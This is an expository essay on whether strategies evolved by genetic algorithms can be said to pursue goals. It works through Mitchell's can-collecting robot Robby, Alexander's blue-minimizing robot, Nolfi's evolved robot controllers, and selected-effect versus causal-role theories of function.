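# Whether a strategy evolved by a genetic algorithm can be described as pursuing a goal

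## The robot that evolved to collect cans

A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and breeds the better ones through recombination and random mutation. The computer scientist John Holland developed the method at the University of Michigan and described it in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Engineers have since used it for aircraft and computer chips, and drug companies use it to look for new medicines. In an interview for Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's online course site, the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest said genetic algorithms are worth caring about both as a simple model of Darwinian evolution and as a strategy for designing things.

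Such a search often produces a program that does its job well and that nobody wrote. People who watch the program work readily say that it is trying to do the job. It is less clear whether this is a good description, because the program need not contain an explicit aim, and the person who set up the search may not know how the program works. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who took Holland's class as a graduate student, built a teaching example small enough to inspect digit by digit.

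### Robby's world

Mitchell's introduction to complex systems, *Complexity* (2009), describes Robby, a simulated robot in a walled grid of 10 by 10 squares, about half of which contain empty soda cans. Robby was modeled on a real robot named Herbert, which rolled from office to office collecting empty cans. Mitchell says in a lecture for Complexity Explorer that Jonathan Connell, a student of the roboticist Rodney Brooks at MIT, built Herbert in the 1980s.

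At each step, Robby senses the square it stands on and the neighbouring squares to the north, south, east and west. Each square is empty, contains a can or is a wall. Robby then performs one of seven actions: moving in one of those four directions, moving in a random direction, staying put, or bending down to pick up a can. It has no memory of what it sensed in earlier steps.

The simulator scores each cleaning session, which lasts 200 actions. The robot gains 10 points for picking up a can, loses 1 for bending down where there is no can, and loses 5 for walking into a wall, which leaves it where it was. A room holds about 50 cans, so no strategy can average more than about 500 points.

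Mitchell calls these points rewards and fines, which could mislead because the robot has no sensor for them. The simulator adds them up, and the total affects only what happens to the robot's strategy after the session.

### A strategy as a string of digits

A strategy here assigns an action to every situation the robot can perceive (machine-learning researchers call this a policy). The robot perceives five squares, each with three possible contents, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 situations. Nearly half of them (115) can never arise, because the robot never stands inside a wall or has walls on two opposite sides, but Mitchell includes them in the list. The strategy is a lookup table with one action written beside each situation, and the robot does no calculation between sensing and acting.

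The situations always come in the same order, so the column of actions is enough. Mitchell codes the actions as digits: 0 for north, 1 for south, 2 for east, 3 for west, 4 for staying put, 5 for picking up and 6 for a random move. A whole strategy is then a string of 243 digits. Her ordering amounts to counting in base 3. Let an empty square count 0, a can 1 and a wall 2, and let N, S, E, W and C stand for the contents of the four neighbours and the current square. The position to look up is

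81N + 27S + 9E + 3W + C + 1.

With nothing in sight the robot uses the first digit. With a can underfoot and nothing else nearby it uses the second.

Each session starts in the north-west corner. If the robot has walls to the north and west, an empty square to the south, a can to the east and nothing in its own square, its situation is position 178. In one of Mitchell's examples of a bad strategy, the entry for this situation is "move west", and the robot hits the wall. In a lecture for Complexity Explorer, she follows it for two more steps. The robot bounces back into the same square, senses the same situation and repeats the action, so its score after three steps is −15, and it would continue this way until the end of the session. The robot cannot learn from a collision, so its behaviour can improve only if the string changes.

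There are 7 possible digits for each of 243 positions, hence 7<sup>243</sup> possible strategies, a number with 206 digits. Nobody can try them all.

### How the genetic algorithm works

Mitchell's algorithm searches this space in the following steps.

1. It generates 200 strings of 243 random digits.
2. It scores every string. The robot follows the string through 100 cleaning sessions, each with a new random layout of cans, and the average score is the string's fitness. The scoring rule is the fitness function.
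3. It picks two parents at random, with odds that favour the fitter strings.
4. It cuts both parents at the same randomly chosen point and swaps the tails. One child gets the front of the first parent and the back of the second, and the other child gets the remaining pieces.
5. With a small probability it replaces digits in each child with random ones.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until there are 200 children. The old generation dies out, and the algorithm returns to step 2 with the new one.

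Mitchell ran this for 1,000 generations. She says she chose the round numbers somewhat arbitrarily and that others would also work. Her book does not give the mutation rate. Fletcher's (2010) course slides on the same example, *Exploring Complexity In Science and Technology*, give 0.005 per digit as an illustration, or about one altered digit per child.

Over the whole run, the algorithm scores at most 200,000 different strings, a tiny fraction of the total. It makes progress because a child inherits long stretches of digits from strings that already did comparatively well. The child also inherits their bad digits, which can persist for many generations if the good ones outweigh them. The algorithm evaluates each string only by its average score, never digit by digit, and the rest of the process is copying and chance.

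### The scores

Before she ran the algorithm, Mitchell wrote a strategy by hand for comparison. If there is a can in the robot's current square, the robot picks it up. If not, it moves to a neighbouring square that has a can, or in a random direction if none does. Over 10,000 test sessions, this strategy averaged 346 points, or roughly 35 cans out of 50.

The random strings of the first generation were far worse. The lowest score was −825, not far above the −1,000 a robot would get by walking into a wall 200 times. Depending on the layout, the lowest-scoring string made the robot stand still, hit a wall repeatedly, or keep trying to pick up a can that was not there. The progress of the best string in each generation is shown below. The descriptions and most of the scores come from Mitchell's book, and the figures for generations 200 and 1,000 come from her Complexity Explorer lecture on the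 evolved behaviour.

| Generation | Best score | What the best strategy did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −81 | Got stuck or hit walls, with an occasional can by luck |
| 10 | 0 | Mostly stood still, which at least costs nothing |
| 200 | 240 | Often moved to cans and picked them up; moved at random when none were in sight |
| 250 | about 346 | Equalled the hand-written strategy |
| 400 | above 400 | Lost time mainly through random moves |
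| 800 | not given | Left some cans in place as markers |
| 900 | not given | Circled the edge of the room almost without error |
| 1,000 | 492 | Did both reliably |

In another lecture for Complexity Explorer, Mitchell shows the best score rising in jumps between plateaus. It also fluctuates slightly because the same string gets a different score when the cans are laid out differently.

That wobble probably also explains why her sources give different scores for the final strategy. The figure of 492 is the best score within generation 1,000. The lecture that shows the plateaus gives 486 for the best evolved strategy, and so do Fletcher's slides, but neither specifies the number of sessions. The book gives 483, which Mitchell got by running the fittest string of the last generation on 10,000 new sessions. The book and the lecture that reports 492 have the same best scores for generations 1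 and 10, so they seem to describe the same run. Differences of this size are unsurprising because the number of cans in a room varies with a standard deviation of 5, or 50 points, and averaging over 100 rooms still leaves an error of about 5 points either way. Choosing the top scorer out of 200 also favours strings that had a lucky set of rooms. The most reliable figure is 483, which means about 48 cans out of 50.

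The comparison with 346 makes the algorithm look a little better than it should. Mitchell admits that her strategy was not as smart as it could have been and can leave the robot cycling around empty squares. A patient programmer could presumably have written a better one. Still, Mitchell had not thought of what the evolved strategy does.

### The can left behind

Mitchell could not tell from the string why it worked, so she wrote a program that displayed the robot's moves. She watched the robot under both strategies and found two important differences.

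One difference is how the robot searches when no can is in range. The hand-written strategy moves it at random, while the evolved one sends it east until it reaches a can or a wall, then north, and then counter-clockwise around the edge of the room until a can comes into range. The robot finds cans faster this way and does not crash into walls.

The other is stranger: in certain situations the robot stands on a can and does not pick it up, although doing so would earn 10 points at once. Mitchell decoded one entry of this kind, position 32, which covers the situation with cans underfoot, to the west and to the south, and nothing to the north or east. The hand-written strategy has a 5 ("pick up") at that position, while the evolved one has a 3 ("move west").

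The smallest cluster that fits, those three cans with no other cans or walls nearby, shows what this achieves. Both strings are in Mitchell's book, and looking up each situation in turn gives the following sequences.

| Step | Evolved strategy | Hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 32: move west | Position 32: pick up |
| 2 | Position 11: pick up | Position 31: move west |
| 3 | Position 10: move east, back to the can it left | Position 2: pick up |
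| 4 | Position 29: pick up | Position 1: move at random |
| 5 | Position 28: move south | Depends on chance |
| 6 | Position 2: pick up | Depends on chance |

After three steps, the hand-written strategy has collected two cans and the evolved strategy one. But under the hand-written strategy, the third can is now diagonal to the robot and out of range, and the robot has no memory of having sensed it. It moves at random, with an even chance that its next step brings the can back into range. Under the evolved strategy, the robot empties the western square and then senses the can it left to the east. The table's entry for that situation is "move east", which brings the southern can back into range. The robot clears the cluster in six actions, with no random moves.

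Picking up cans too early can leave more behind when the cluster is larger. In Mitchell's illustration, the evolved strategy clears a larger cluster completely over eleven time steps, while the hand-written strategy collects two cans and leaves the robot stranded beside the rest. The evolved string treats rows similarly. Its entry at position 14, for cans to the east, to the west and underfoot, is again "move west". A robot that starts in the middle of an isolated east–west row walks over cans until it reaches the western end, then works its way back east, picking up every one. If it started picking up cans at once, it would split the row in two and lose sight of one half.

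In her lecture on the evolved behaviour, Mitchell calls this a kind of external memory. The robot cannot store the fact that more cans lie to the east, but a can on the floor serves as a record of it.

She also tested whether the habit affects the score. Much as geneticists disable a gene to see what changes in the organism, Mitchell changed every entry for a situation with a can underfoot to "pick up" and left the other entries alone. The average score fell from 483 to 443, or about four cans per session. This is good evidence that leaving cans raises the score, at least in a string whose other entries evolved alongside the habit. The habit accounts for only part of the strategy's lead over the hand-written rules, since the robot still scores almost 100 points more without it.

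Around generation 200, when the best score was 240, the leading strategy already made the robot walk past cans. In the session that Mitchell shows in the Complexity Explorer lecture, the robot passes over a can, picks up one further down, comes back up for another and then heads down again. She remarks that the trait was not a good one at this stage, because it used up time the robot needed for collecting. Over later generations, the algorithm limited the habit to situations where it helps. In her book, she dates the marker trick proper to about generation 800.

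Mitchell offers this as an example of exaptation, the biologists' term for a trait whose function changes during evolution. The term may not quite fit, because a change of function requires an earlier function, and she does not name one. The early version may have been a fault that survived because it was in the same strings as better digits.

Readers can repeat the experiment. Mitchell provides her code on a page titled *Robby The Robot Genetic Algorithm*, and Marshall's *A Genetic Algorithm for Robby the Robot* makes the experiment a programming assignment for undergraduates. A new run starts from different random strings, so it may not produce the same 243 digits.

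### Three ways to describe the robot

It is hard to describe the left-behind can without using the language of purpose. Mitchell writes in her book that the can lets the robot "remember" the others, putting the verb in quotation marks, and she says in the lecture that the algorithm figured out a way around the robot's lack of memory. Scott Alexander gives another example in his essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He imagines a machine programmed to sweep a camera and fire a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold, and observes that anyone watching would say it exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

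For Robby there are three candidate descriptions. Each has something to say about the moment when it steps west off a can.

- A stored-rule description cites the situation-action rules that the robot holds: its sensors registered situation 32, and the digit at position 32 is a 3.
- A selection-history description cites the past effects that led the algorithm to keep those rules: earlier strings with this entry tended to collect more cans and so left more copies (philosophers of biology call an effect of this sort a selected-effect function).
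- A goal description cites an outcome towards which the robot's actions are directed: it left the can in order to collect the whole cluster, which is how an observer would put it who took what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

Someone could give all three descriptions of the same step without obvious contradiction. But people who offer the first often mean it to replace the third. They argue that the robot does not want anything because it is only a table. Does accepting one description give a reason to give up another, or do they answer different questions about the same robot?

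## Describing the robot by its stored rules

People who think the table settles the matter can make their case in two lines. Write x for the state of the room at a given moment, meaning where the robot stands and where the remaining cans are. The sensors reduce x to one of the 243 situations, s(x). The table, T, supplies an action for that situation, and the simulator's rules, F, turn the old state and the action into a new state:

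action = T(s(x))

next x = F(x, action)

The session consists only of 200 such rounds. The random-move action depends on chance, but anyone who knows the random outcomes, table T and the starting layout can work out every step the robot will take and every point it will score. T has no entry for a clean room or for the number of cans left. Adding that the robot wants to collect cans changes none of the predicted moves, so the goal looks superfluous.

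The case has some support from cognitive science. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, argues that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning or even concepts if its senses pick out the properties that matter for its task, though he thinks there is a limit to how far such a creature can go. Robby is probably well within that limit, since its sensors directly detect the three categories it needs (empty, can, wall).

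### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* argues for a similar conclusion with an even simpler machine. Its premises are as follows.

1. The program is short, and Alexander gives all of it: drive forward a set distance, sweep the camera, fire the laser at anything blue enough, drive on.
2. An onlooker would explain this by the goal of reducing blue. Perhaps it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon against enemies in blue uniforms.
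3. Now put it in a room with a gray projector that casts a blue hologram. On every visit the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect. A machine that aimed to reduce blue would shoot the projector.
4. Put a color-inverting lens over the camera. The robot does nothing to prevent this and nothing to correct for it. It now shoots yellow things.
5. Human-level intelligence in a side module makes no difference as long as the old program still controls the laser. The module could understand holograms perfectly well while the laser went on firing at them.
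6. One can always rewrite the goal to fit, for instance as minimizing whatever registers as blue in the current visual system, holograms excepted. Alexander calls this overfitting a curve.
7. The people who built the robot may have had a goal. That goal was theirs, and to assign it to the robot is to confuse two levels.

He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximizer, in this sense, chooses its actions to get as much as possible of some quantity it values.

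One argument is that the essay's first paragraph contains the whole program, which includes nothing about lenses. A better argument is that an observer who attributes the goal to the robot will expect things that do not happen. This second argument would work even for someone who had never read the program.

Suppose someone glues a can to the floor of Robby's room, with nothing else nearby. The evolved table's entry for that situation is "pick up". The can doesn't move and Robby can't remember trying, so it keeps bending down until the session ends. An observer who thought Robby was trying to clear the room would have expected it to give up and look for other cans.

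In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, someone the others call Richard describes the robot using control theory, the engineering study of devices that hold some quantity near a set value. In his description, the quantity is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the difference. He argues that the robot doesn't need to represent any of this, and that it is still a control system even though it cannot correct a disturbance such as a hologram.

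Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He had already contrasted his machine with an imaginary robot that really does have the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram that robot to make cars, it would try to stop him, because reprogramming would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would let anyone change its program. Alexander considers the imaginary robot's kind of stability across contexts part of what the word "goal" means.

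That is a rather strict standard. Another commenter objected that systems need not pursue their goals efficiently, and that people often don't. A system may still have a goal even if it pursues it stupidly or fails to protect it from tampering.

Richard's best example is a thermostat. When removed from the wall, it is a pure stimulus-response device in which heating or cooling the sensor closes or opens a switch. Once it is reinstalled, nobody can set the sensor's temperature as freely, because the thermostat acts on the room to counteract the change. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the rest of the room gets cold. An experimenter who recorded only the candle and the room temperature would conclude that candles cool rooms, and would stay puzzled until he found out about the thermostat.

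Alexander accepted the thermostat as a control system, though he still classed his own blue robot as stimulus and response. Earlier in the exchange, he had conceded that the robot has goals on a broad enough definition, and had offered to restate his thesis as the claim that its goals are not context-independent and reflective. This claim is much weaker than the essay's conclusion and much easier to defend.

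A commenter who follows Dennett responded differently, arguing that a goal ascription is only as good as the predictions it yields, so the inverting lens gives observers a reason to correct the ascription. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many corrections an observer may make before the goal becomes the overfitted curve that Alexander complains about.

### Which entries the robot can use

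If the table is to replace the goal, it is worth asking how much of the table describes anything the robot does. The 115 situations that can never arise are easy to count. The robot's own square is never a wall, which leaves 2 possible contents out of 3. In an open room, the squares to the north and south are never both walls, which leaves 8 of the 9 combinations for that pair. The east–west pair also has 8. Hence there are

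8 × 8 × 2 = 128

entries that the robot can use, and 243 − 128 = 115 that it cannot.

Counting the situations by location also gives 128. Away from the walls, each of the five squares is empty or holds a can, which makes 32 situations. Along an edge, one of the five is a wall, so each of the four edges has 16 situations, or 64 together. In a corner, two are walls, so each of the four corners has 8, or 32 together.

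A particular robot may use far fewer entries. In Mitchell's example of a bad strategy, the robot runs into the wall from its starting corner and uses a single entry for the whole session.

Since the 115 idle entries never affect the score, the genetic algorithm cannot select good ones over bad. They are passed on with whatever useful digits are on the same string. For any given behaviour in Mitchell's rooms, there are 7<sup>115</sup> strings (a 98-digit number) that produce it exactly.

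In *Evolution and modularity*, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013) repeated Mitchell's experiment with a mutation rate of 0.005 per digit. At that rate, a digit mutates about five times along a line of descent 1,000 generations long. Mutations to an idle digit don't affect the robot's performance, so the digit's final value is an accident.

The accidents can matter once the room changes. When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen added a few randomly placed walls, the average score of their successful robot collapsed. A single wall block in the second column from the west is enough to make the robot use an idle entry, because the edge square beside the block then has walls to its east and west, and a robot that circles the room will eventually step onto that square.

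If there are no cans around, this situation is position 25. A digit for north or south moves the robot out of the square, and the digit for a random move will do so eventually. Any of the other four digits, which stand for moving east, moving west, staying put and picking up, leaves the robot in the same square, sensing the same thing, for the rest of the session. If the digit is a random leftover, the probability that it traps the robot is four in seven.

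Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen do not attribute the collapse to idle entries, which are unlikely to be the whole reason for it. Entries that worked well before must also fail, because the robot cannot tell a wall in the middle of the room from one at the edge. Still, the stored rules are an odd candidate for the one true description of the robot's behaviour, because nearly half of them describe nothing it does in the rooms it evolved in.

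### Where the route comes from

The string of digits specifies no order of events, though it looks like a list of steps for the robot to carry out from first to last. Calcott (2020), in *A Roomful of Robovacs*, thinks that this sort of misreading has confused a debate in biology about whether genes are like a computer program. Critics of the comparison often have in mind what he calls a batch program, which takes some input, works through a series of steps and stops with an answer. One example is a program that lists the first hundred prime numbers.

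Most programs people use today are interactive. They take input repeatedly, and something outside the program determines the order in which its parts run. A word processor has no middle in the way a prime-number program does, because the person at the keyboard decides what comes next.

The outside influence can be the robot's surroundings rather than a person, as with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its program steers it in response to its sensors, and its movement changes what the sensors detect next. Calcott never uploaded a plan of his house to his robovac. Its path on a given day depended on both the layout of the house and the program's responses.

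Robby's table is interactive in the same way. If the layout of the cans changes, the robot uses the entries in a different order or uses different ones. The opening argument therefore needs to be qualified, because the rules fix an action for each situation but fix the route only in combination with the room. Calcott distinguishes control from sufficiency. A program controls an outcome if changing the program would change what happens, even if the program alone is not sufficient for that outcome. Replacing the 3 at position 32 with a 5 changes what happens to a cluster of cans, although no digit or group of digits contains the cluster.

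The table doesn't even determine what the actions achieve. One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagined blue aliens who thrive on laser energy and would take the machine for an automatic baby feeder, though its program would be the same. In Robby's case, the simulator, not the table, makes a can disappear when the robot bends down.

None of this means the robot has a goal. A stone tumbling down a hillside also follows a path that nobody stored in it and that depends on both the stone and the hill. Calcott does describe a robovac's actions as directed to one outcome, a clean house, but his argument about programs doesn't need that description. The argument does show that a person could know all 243 digits and still not know that the robot circles the room.

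### Sensors and motors, approach and avoidance

The difference between what a robot stores and what an observer sees is easier to study in a machine that evolved to do nearly the same job as Robby. *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots* (Nolfi, 1996) describes controllers evolved for the Khepera, a real robot 55 millimetres across with two wheels and a gripper. Its arena measured 60 by 35 centimetres and contained five cylinders covered in white paper as garbage. The robot had to find a cylinder, pick it up, carry it to the wall and drop it outside.

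Neural networks controlled the robot. Each had seven sensory inputs and four outputs, two for the speeds of the wheels and two for triggering the pick-up and release movements. Nolfi compared five architectures:

- a simple network that connected the sensors directly to the motors;
- a network with a hidden layer of four units in between;
- a recurrent network, which fed two extra outputs back in as inputs and so had some memory;
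- a network with two modules that he designed around the obvious halves of the job, one in control when the gripper was empty and the other when it was full;
- an "emergent modular" network, in which two modules competed for control of each output and evolution settled which of them won in which situation.

Each run of the genetic algorithm began with 100 random genotypes, strings of bits that encoded the strengths of the network's connections. In simulation, every network went through 15 epochs of up to 200 actions, and an epoch ended early if the robot released an object correctly. The algorithm then made five copies of each of the 20 best networks, with mutations. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and Nolfi did 10 runs with each architecture.

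All five architectures learned the task to some degree, but the simple network finished significantly worse than the other four. The emergent modular network was significantly ahead of the rest by about generation 200 and kept a lead until about generation 500, after which most of the others caught up. The difference was larger on the real robot. Nolfi gave the best controller from each run 5,000 cycles to clear the arena without a mistake, such as hitting a wall or trying to grasp one. Seven of the 10 emergent modular controllers succeeded, compared with one or two of 10 for each of the other architectures.

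He then looked for the parts of the successful controllers that produced approaching, avoiding and so on. Here he uses a distinction he credits to Sharkey and Heemskerk. A *proximal* description gives the robot's motor response to each state of its sensors. A *distal* description uses an observer's terms, such as "approach" and "avoid", for the result of a whole sequence of such responses. Distal behaviour depends on the robot's body and surroundings as well as its controller, so a robot that is simple in proximal terms can look complicated from outside. Robby's table is a proximal description, while "circles the edge of the room" and "collects cans" are distal ones.

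The modules did not match the distal behaviours. In one of the best robots, a single module controlled the left wheel throughout, and single modules also controlled picking up and releasing. Only the right wheel had two modules that alternated, and both were active in every phase an observer would distinguish: looking for a target, approaching it, avoiding it, and carrying it to the wall. Nolfi found the same pattern in the other robots he examined, though it was harder to interpret where more modules were involved.

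To find out what the modules were doing, he drew up a table much like Robby's. He divided the positions of a nearby object into 180 directions and 20 distances, for both walls and targets, with the gripper empty and with it full, which gave 14,400 sensory situations. The table showed that robots tended to change modules where two nearly identical sensor readings required very different movements, for instance when an object straight ahead might be either a wall or a target.

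Nolfi gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, different distal behaviours often need the same movements, because the robot can tell a wall from a target only from a few positions. Separate modules would be no use elsewhere. Second, a controller built from modules for behaviours such as avoiding walls and approaching targets would need another mechanism to pick the right module every time. That mechanism would have to classify objects correctly from every position, which is harder than the original task.

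This gives some support to describing the robot by its rules, because the words "approach" and "avoid" don't refer to any part of the controller. But the genetic algorithm selected these robots mainly by how many cylinders they got out of the arena, which is a distal outcome. The map of 14,400 situations records what the motors do in each one. To learn from it that the arena ends up clear, a reader would have to add the arena and work through what happens step by step.

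The experiment also has a counterpart to Robby's idle entries. At first, robots carrying a cylinder failed to avoid other cylinders. They met that situation too rarely for selection to act on how they handled it, and a penalty in the scoring rule helped little. Nolfi got the behaviour he wanted by placing a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up.

### Strategies without parts of their own

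Nolfi warns that his conclusion may hold only, or especially, for neural networks, in which a single set of connections cannot easily produce sharply different responses to similar inputs. A lookup table doesn't have this limitation, since each entry can differ freely from its neighbours. Even so, Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found a similar mismatch in Robby.

Their best evolved strategies overtook a hand-written one after about 800 generations and finished with 480 points, against 440 for the hand-written one. Their hand-written strategy was evidently much better than Mitchell's, which averaged 346. In a robot from generation 1,500 they found the trick of leaving cans as markers, but it took slightly different forms in different situations, and they describe it as a collection of sub-strategies that evolved independently. The trick was also part of how the robot searched. The robot followed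 the walls, left them when it detected a can, used the marker trick where it could, and then went straight back to the south wall to continue its round.

No stretch of the string is used only for the marker trick. In the six-step cluster from the previous section, the robot leaves a can, picks up the one to the west, and then returns because the entry at position 10, for a lone can to the east, is "move east". The same entry serves ordinary collecting just as much, because it takes the robot to any lone can to its east. If the entry were "move north" instead, the robot would move away after picking up one can, and the 3 at position 32 would become a disadvantage. Whether a digit helps or hurts depends on other digits, some far away on the string.

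Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen hold that understanding a system means being able to infer what would happen if parts of it were different. This requires a description whose parts can be changed one at a time without uncontrollable effects on the rest. Single entries are too small, because nobody can infer how changing one will affect the score. The marker trick and the wall-following are the right size, but Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen say they are so intertwined that neither can be altered independently. They call this a flat architecture, with few levels of order between the single entry and the behaviour as a whole.

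This goes a little too far, at least for Robby. Mitchell changed the marker habit more or less by itself when she set every entry with a can in Robby's current square to "pick up", and the score fell by 40 points. She answered a what-if question about a middle-sized part of the strategy by running the simulation, and could hardly have answered it by reading the digits. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen allow that a person with a computer may understand a design that a person alone cannot.

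Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen are also careful not to overgeneralize their finding that evolution can produce designs without separable parts, since nobody has shown that it must. Most of the metabolic and gene-regulatory networks that biologists study are modular. Kashtan and Alon evolved networks for tasks whose subgoals kept changing, and found that these networks tended to become modular. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen tried a version of this with Robby, starting with a world without walls, where the edges of the grid join up, then adding walls and finally random obstacles. The robots learned faster, but the population often lost its variety too early to reach the best strategy.

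It is true that the robot leaves cans as markers, and this behavior has a measurable effect on the score, but the table has no separate entry for it. Anyone who denies that the robot has a goal because the table has no separate entry for one would also have to deny that it leaves cans as markers.

### From complete rules to no goal

The opening argument is therefore partly right. The table, the room and the dice together determine the robot's route, though the table alone does not. Does this mean the robot has no goal?

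In his first comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Richard argues that saying the robot has no goal because it runs a certain program is like saying it has no goal because it consists of atoms. He thinks a goal can be completely explained and still exist, as a rainbow does even though physicists can account for every ray of light in it. He contrasts this with kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, which turned out not to exist.

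The simulation of Robby runs on a computer, and someone who knew the state of every circuit could predict each of Robby's moves without knowing about position 32 in the table. If a complete description at one level leaves nothing true to say at a higher level, then the table is as unnecessary as the goal. Anyone who accepts the rules but rejects the goal on these grounds needs a reason to stop at the rules instead of describing only the circuits.

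An obvious reason to prefer describing the robot by its rules is that the digits are stored in the robot and the goal is not. That may be a good argument, but it depends on the idea that an agent can have a goal only if something inside it represents the goal, and no longer on the table being complete. Many people accept this idea and others reject it, and examining the table cannot settle the disagreement.

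Higher-level descriptions also capture what different low-level ones have in common. The 7<sup>115</sup> strings that behave identically in Mitchell's rooms each have a different list of rules. The differences between these lists don't help explain why the room ends up nearly free of cans, because all the strings produce that result through the same behavior.

However, the comparison with atoms shows only that a lower-level description does not rule out a goal. The same argument would apply to a stone with the goal of reaching the ground, since the stone also consists of atoms. Showing that a goal is real, like a rainbow, and not imaginary, like a kobold, takes further evidence. A higher-level description must at least agree with the lower-level one about what happens, which is why Alexander's hologram and lens examples still count as objections. In the room with the projector, for instance,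 "it reduces the amount of blue" is false.

In the rooms where Robby evolved, the description "it collects the cans" fits what the robot does about 48 times out of 50. The description fits badly when someone glues down a can, and probably no better in Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's rooms with extra walls. These failures are evidence against a general goal of clearing rooms. They are less clear evidence against a narrower goal, because an agent can pursue a goal and still fail when conditions are too difficult for it.

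The completeness of the rules therefore gives no reason to affirm or deny that the robot has a goal. The table also doesn't show why it contains these rules rather than others. Position 32 holds a 3, for example, but the robot would follow a 5 there in the same way.

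## Describing the robot by what it was selected for

According to the selection-history description, the digit at position 32 is a 3 because earlier strings with a 3 there collected more cans than strings without it. Several philosophers think that such a history gives the digit a purpose as well as a cause.

### Purpose as a past effect

The modern version of the idea comes from Larry Wright's 1973 article *Functions*. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate and describes much of the later work as a refinement of it.

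Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the definition of a thing's function as the effect that explains why it is there needed refining. In his example, a scientist's hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but nobody would call releasing gas its function.

Ruth Millikan's theory deals with such cases by requiring a history of copying or making. She developed it in a 1984 book, and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version. An item has F as its "proper function" (proper in the sense of "its own") if it meets one of two conditions:

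- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly thanks to the properties it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
- It comes from a device whose own function is to bring about F, and which normally does so by making things of this kind. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function.

The leak meets neither condition. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines proper function in biology more simply, as the effect for which natural selection selected a trait.

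Millikan and Neander disagree about what sort of definition this is. Neander is analyzing a concept that biologists use, so she has to answer the objection that William Harvey knew the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan thinks conceptual analysis is a confused project. She intends her definition to be like the chemist's definition of water as H<sub>2</sub>O, which people did not need to know to recognize water.

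Both want to allow for failure. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its job, so its present abilities can't be what gives it that job. Biologists use the word "adaptation" in a similarly historical way. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call the human appendix an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, because people no longer need to digest cellulose.

### Purpose as a present contribution

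Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that this approach is wrong about what functions explain. The heart's function helps explain how blood circulates, but not why animals have hearts.

His model is an assembly line, which can make a product because each worker or machine can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker does many things during a shift, but his function is only what we must cite to explain the line's output. In general, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of what s can do, if x can φ and this ability is part of the analysis's correct account of what s can do. Describing parts by their functions is most useful when the parts are simple and it takes a lot of organization for them to produce a sophisticated overall capacity.

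Cummins allows one exception, which is that a function can explain why something is there if someone put it there to perform that function. For example, a sundial has a gnomon, the part that casts the shadow, because someone wanted to tell the time. But suppose the gnomon is a fragment of a ruined building that happened to fall onto a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is now the fragment's function, but it doesn't explain why the fragment is there.

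He denies that natural selection can take the place of the sundial maker. Freshwater protozoans have an organ, the contractile vacuole, that pumps out excess water. Some marine protozoans have it too, although they face the opposite problem. Both almost certainly have it because their inherited genetic plans specify it. Mutation changes these plans regardless of what the changes will do. In his words, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues against him that the functions of evolved structures can be among the causes of their presence.

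Millikan replies that Cummins has explained what it is to *function as* something, which is different from having a purpose. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle but have no purpose. This distinction seems fair, and the two notions give the same result for some entries in Robby's table and different results for others.

### Three entries in the table

The digit 5 ("pick up") at position 2 applies when the robot has a can underfoot and nothing else in sight. Later copies of this digit exist because earlier copies collected cans. The digit also contributes to the robot's present capacity to clear a room, so Millikan's and Cummins's theories assign it the same function. The theories disagree if someone glues the can to the floor. On Millikan's theory, the digit still has the function of removing the can but fails to perform it. On Cummins's theory, a thing cannot have a function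 that it is unable to perform, so the digit does not have that function in this situation.

The 3 ("move west") at position 32, which makes the robot leave a can inside a cluster, contributes to the same capacity. The evidence is that the robot lost 40 points when Mitchell removed the habit. But her experiment measured what the habit does in the finished strategy, which is its Cummins function, so the result is only indirect evidence of why the algorithm kept the digits.

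The difference is real because the leading string of generation 200 already made the robot walk over cans, which lowered its score. At that stage the habit may have had no selected-effect function and acquired one only after other entries in the string made it useful. Finding out would require saving the strings from the generations in which the digit spread and comparing their scores with and without it. Anyone who reruns Mitchell's code can do this test, which biologists can rarely do for an organ.

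Position 33 is for the situation in which the same cans lie to the south and west but the robot is inside a wall. This cannot happen, so the digit has no effects and no function of either kind. Extra walls can bring other idle entries, such as position 25, into use. If the leftover digit there happens to be a 0 ("move north"), which keeps the robot from getting stuck, Cummins could say that the entry has a function relative to the robot's capacity to get around the new room. On the selected-effect theory, the 0 is only good luck until an algorithm running in such rooms copies it because of this effect.

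### The same table with a different history

Suppose a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type Robby's 243 digits. Even the 128 digits that the robot can use would all be correct only once in 7<sup>128</sup> attempts, a 109-digit number. A robot with this table would behave exactly as Robby does in any room, but no entry in the table would have a proper function.

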